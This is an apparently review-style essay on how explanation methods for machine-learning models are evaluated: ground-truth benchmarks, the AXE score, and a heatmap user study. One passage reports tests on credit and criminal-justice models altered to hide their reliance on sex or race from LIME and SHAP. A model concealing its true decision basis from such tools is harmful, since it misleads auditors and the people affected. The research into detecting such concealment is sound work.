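Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, reject the search for one best method and call the idea of a "true explanation" that methods should approximate a fallacy. They accept ground truth in highly controlled settings, citing as an example CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark Samek helped to create, but they object to carrying the idea over to real-world use.

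They argue against a single best method as follows:

1. Explanation methods measure slightly different things, such as sensitivity to small changes, relevance to the output, or interactions between features.
2. The methods also make different assumptions about the model and the data.
3. So no method is best for every purpose, and several together reveal more than one alone.

This explains only some of the disagreement between methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement may come from harmless differences, such as the choice of baseline, and some from errors like the one that Lee and colleagues found in the DeepLIFT code. Ground-truth values for a precisely defined quantity help to separate errors from harmless differences.

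Biecek and Samek then criticise ground truth itself, using the example of tumour masks drawn by medical experts. They argue that some decisions may have several equally valid explanations, which challenges the idea that each decision has a single correct one. They also note that nobody can construct a ground truth for some problems, and that a mismatch with the ground truth may come from the model instead of the explanation method (the blame problem), but neither point shows that a decision has more than one correct explanation.

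A benchmark can allow for more than one correct explanation by listing every acceptable answer. FunnyBirds does this in its check against the class rules, which accepts any set of parts that is enough to identify the bird. Listing every answer requires the designer to know them all, which is realistic for cartoon birds but rarely for photographs or X-rays.

### The objection to fixed coefficients

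Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, want to do without answer keys altogether. They concentrate on tables of data and propose three principles for scoring local explanations:

- **Local contextualization.** The score should not always favour the same explanation when the input changes.
- **Model relativism.** The score should not always favour the same explanation when the model changes.
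- **On-manifold evaluation.** The score should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

They illustrate the first two with the model

m(x) = β_0 + 0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2

Earlier benchmarks use the model's coefficients, (0.7, 0.3), as the ground truth for every input. One common score, signed rank agreement, is the share of features that have the same rank and sign in the explanation and the ground truth. Any explanation that gives both features positive values and ranks x_1 higher gets a perfect score, whether it is (0.51, 0.49) or (0.99, 0.01). The score would also stay the same if the model's coefficients were (0.99, 0.01), (0.99, 0.98) or (0.02, 0.01). Rawal and colleagues conclude that such scores violate both local contextualization and model relativism.

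The example combines two problems, a coarse score and a fixed key. A finer score solves much of the first problem. Under SIM, which compares exact proportions, the explanation (0.7, 0.3) scores 0.71, 0.80 and 0.97 against the three alternative models, and 1 against the original.

Whether the fixed key is wrong depends on what the scores should measure, as with the earlier weighted sum. If they measure contributions relative to a baseline of zero, the contributions at the input (1, 5) are 0.7 and 1.5, so the coefficients rank the features in the wrong order there. But if the scores measure the effect of a small change, (0.7, 0.3) is correct everywhere, because a linear model responds in the same way at every input and its local explanations therefore need not vary.

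The objection applies unevenly to the three definitions of ground truth. It applies most directly to a priori keys that assign one set of weights to every input. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also criticised such keys in 2026. Only part of the objection applies to other a priori keys, such as the one in BAM, which depends on both the picture and the network.

Identity masks usually satisfy local contextualization, since the mask moves with the object, but they violate model relativism because they stay the same whatever the network has learned. Rawal and colleagues criticise image benchmarks for this. The best reply is that designers should apply a mask only when they have good evidence that the network uses the object and nothing else.

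The objection to fixed coefficients doesn't apply to the intervention definition, because the ground truth under that definition depends on both the input and the model. The need for on-manifold evaluation is a more serious challenge, because removing a part may create an unrealistic input. FunnyBirds reduces this problem by training its networks on incomplete birds, but the problem remains for networks trained only on complete inputs.

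### Scoring without an answer key

Rawal and colleagues propose a score called AXE, based on the idea that the most important features should be the ones that best predict the model's output. For each case, AXE takes the n features that the explanation ranks highest and finds the k cases in the dataset that are most similar to it on those features alone. It then checks whether the model's predictions for these neighbours match its prediction for the original case.

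For example, suppose the data form four equal clusters around (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model outputs 1 when x_1 is positive and 0 otherwise. The output at (2, 2) is 1. If an explanation of that output ranks x_1 highest, the neighbours all have a positive x_1 and an output of 1, so the explanation scores about 1. If it ranks x_2 highest, about half the neighbours have a negative x_1 and an output of 0, so it scores only about 0.5. All the neighbours are real cases, so AXE never runs the model on an altered input.

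The researchers tested AXE on credit and criminal justice models that decided by sex or race but had been altered to hide this from LIME or SHAP. In all ten tests, AXE gave a higher score to explanations that named the protected feature (at least 0.95) than to those that named a decoy (0.68 to 0.77). A score based on changing the features ranked as important failed three of the ten tests, and one based on changing the features ranked as unimportant failed seven.

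AXE can score an explanation without comparing it to a known correct explanation, but when the researchers tested AXE, they could count its successes only because they knew which feature each model used.

AXE also has its own definition of a correct explanation. The earlier model reads only x_1, but x_1 and x_2 are always equal in the data. An explanation that names x_2 gets the same AXE score as one that names x_1, because both features predict the output perfectly. This is reasonable if the aim is to help someone predict the model's output, but the score doesn't show which input the model reads. If another feature closely matched race in the data, an explanation that named it could hide the model's use of race and still score nearly as well as one that named race.

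### Do more correct heatmaps help people?

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether heatmaps help people predict a model's decisions. The 200 participants were from Britain and the United States, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. Each person saw curves of 200 time points and predicted whether an AI would put each curve in class A or class B.

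Each curve was a random walk with an added peak for class A or an added valley for class B. The peak or valley covered 30 time points at a random position and was hard to tell apart from the other bumps. A heatmap highlighted the part of the curve that an AI had supposedly used, but there was no real AI. The researchers assigned the classes by the peak-or-valley rule, so they knew exactly which region was correct.

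The researchers made heatmaps less correct by shifting the highlighted region sideways. At 70% correctness, for example, 70% of the highlighted region lay on the peak or valley and 30% lay beside it. Each participant saw heatmaps at only one level of correctness. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each prediction, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

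| Correctness of the heatmaps | People | Average accuracy | People who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017. The researchers suggest there may be a threshold between 100% and 70%, because going from 70% to 55% caused no meaningful further loss. But accuracy at 70% was only 0.044 above chance, so it had little room to fall. A steady decline that stops at chance would fit the averages equally well.

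Even when the heatmaps were 100% correct, only 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly, and many of the others stayed near chance. Of those 23, only 12 could describe the rule, nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. People also judged their own understanding poorly. At 55% correctness, their average accuracy was close to guessing, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at 100% correctness.

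The study is good evidence that a heatmap can be much less useful when it highlights the wrong place, but the percentages don't carry over directly to other benchmarks. Shifting a heatmap leaves out part of the peak and highlights something irrelevant. A heatmap that covered the whole peak and spread 30% of its relevance elsewhere would also have a mass accuracy of 0.70, yet might be easier to use. The study also had no group without heatmaps, so the results don't show whether the worst heatmaps misled people or failed to help. Biecek and Samek would add that tests on ordinary users provide little evidence about explanations meant for developers.

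The study also can't show which definition of correctness helps people most, because the simulated AI followed the labelling rule perfectly. A correct heatmap was therefore right about both the AI and the task. Baer and colleagues propose varying separately whether a heatmap matches the AI and whether it matches the task. If the AI relied on a shortcut, one group could see heatmaps of the shortcut and another could see heatmaps of the feature the AI should have used. This could test whether people notice the AI's mistake when the heatmap reveals it, and whether a heatmap that matches the task instead of the AI helps or harms them.
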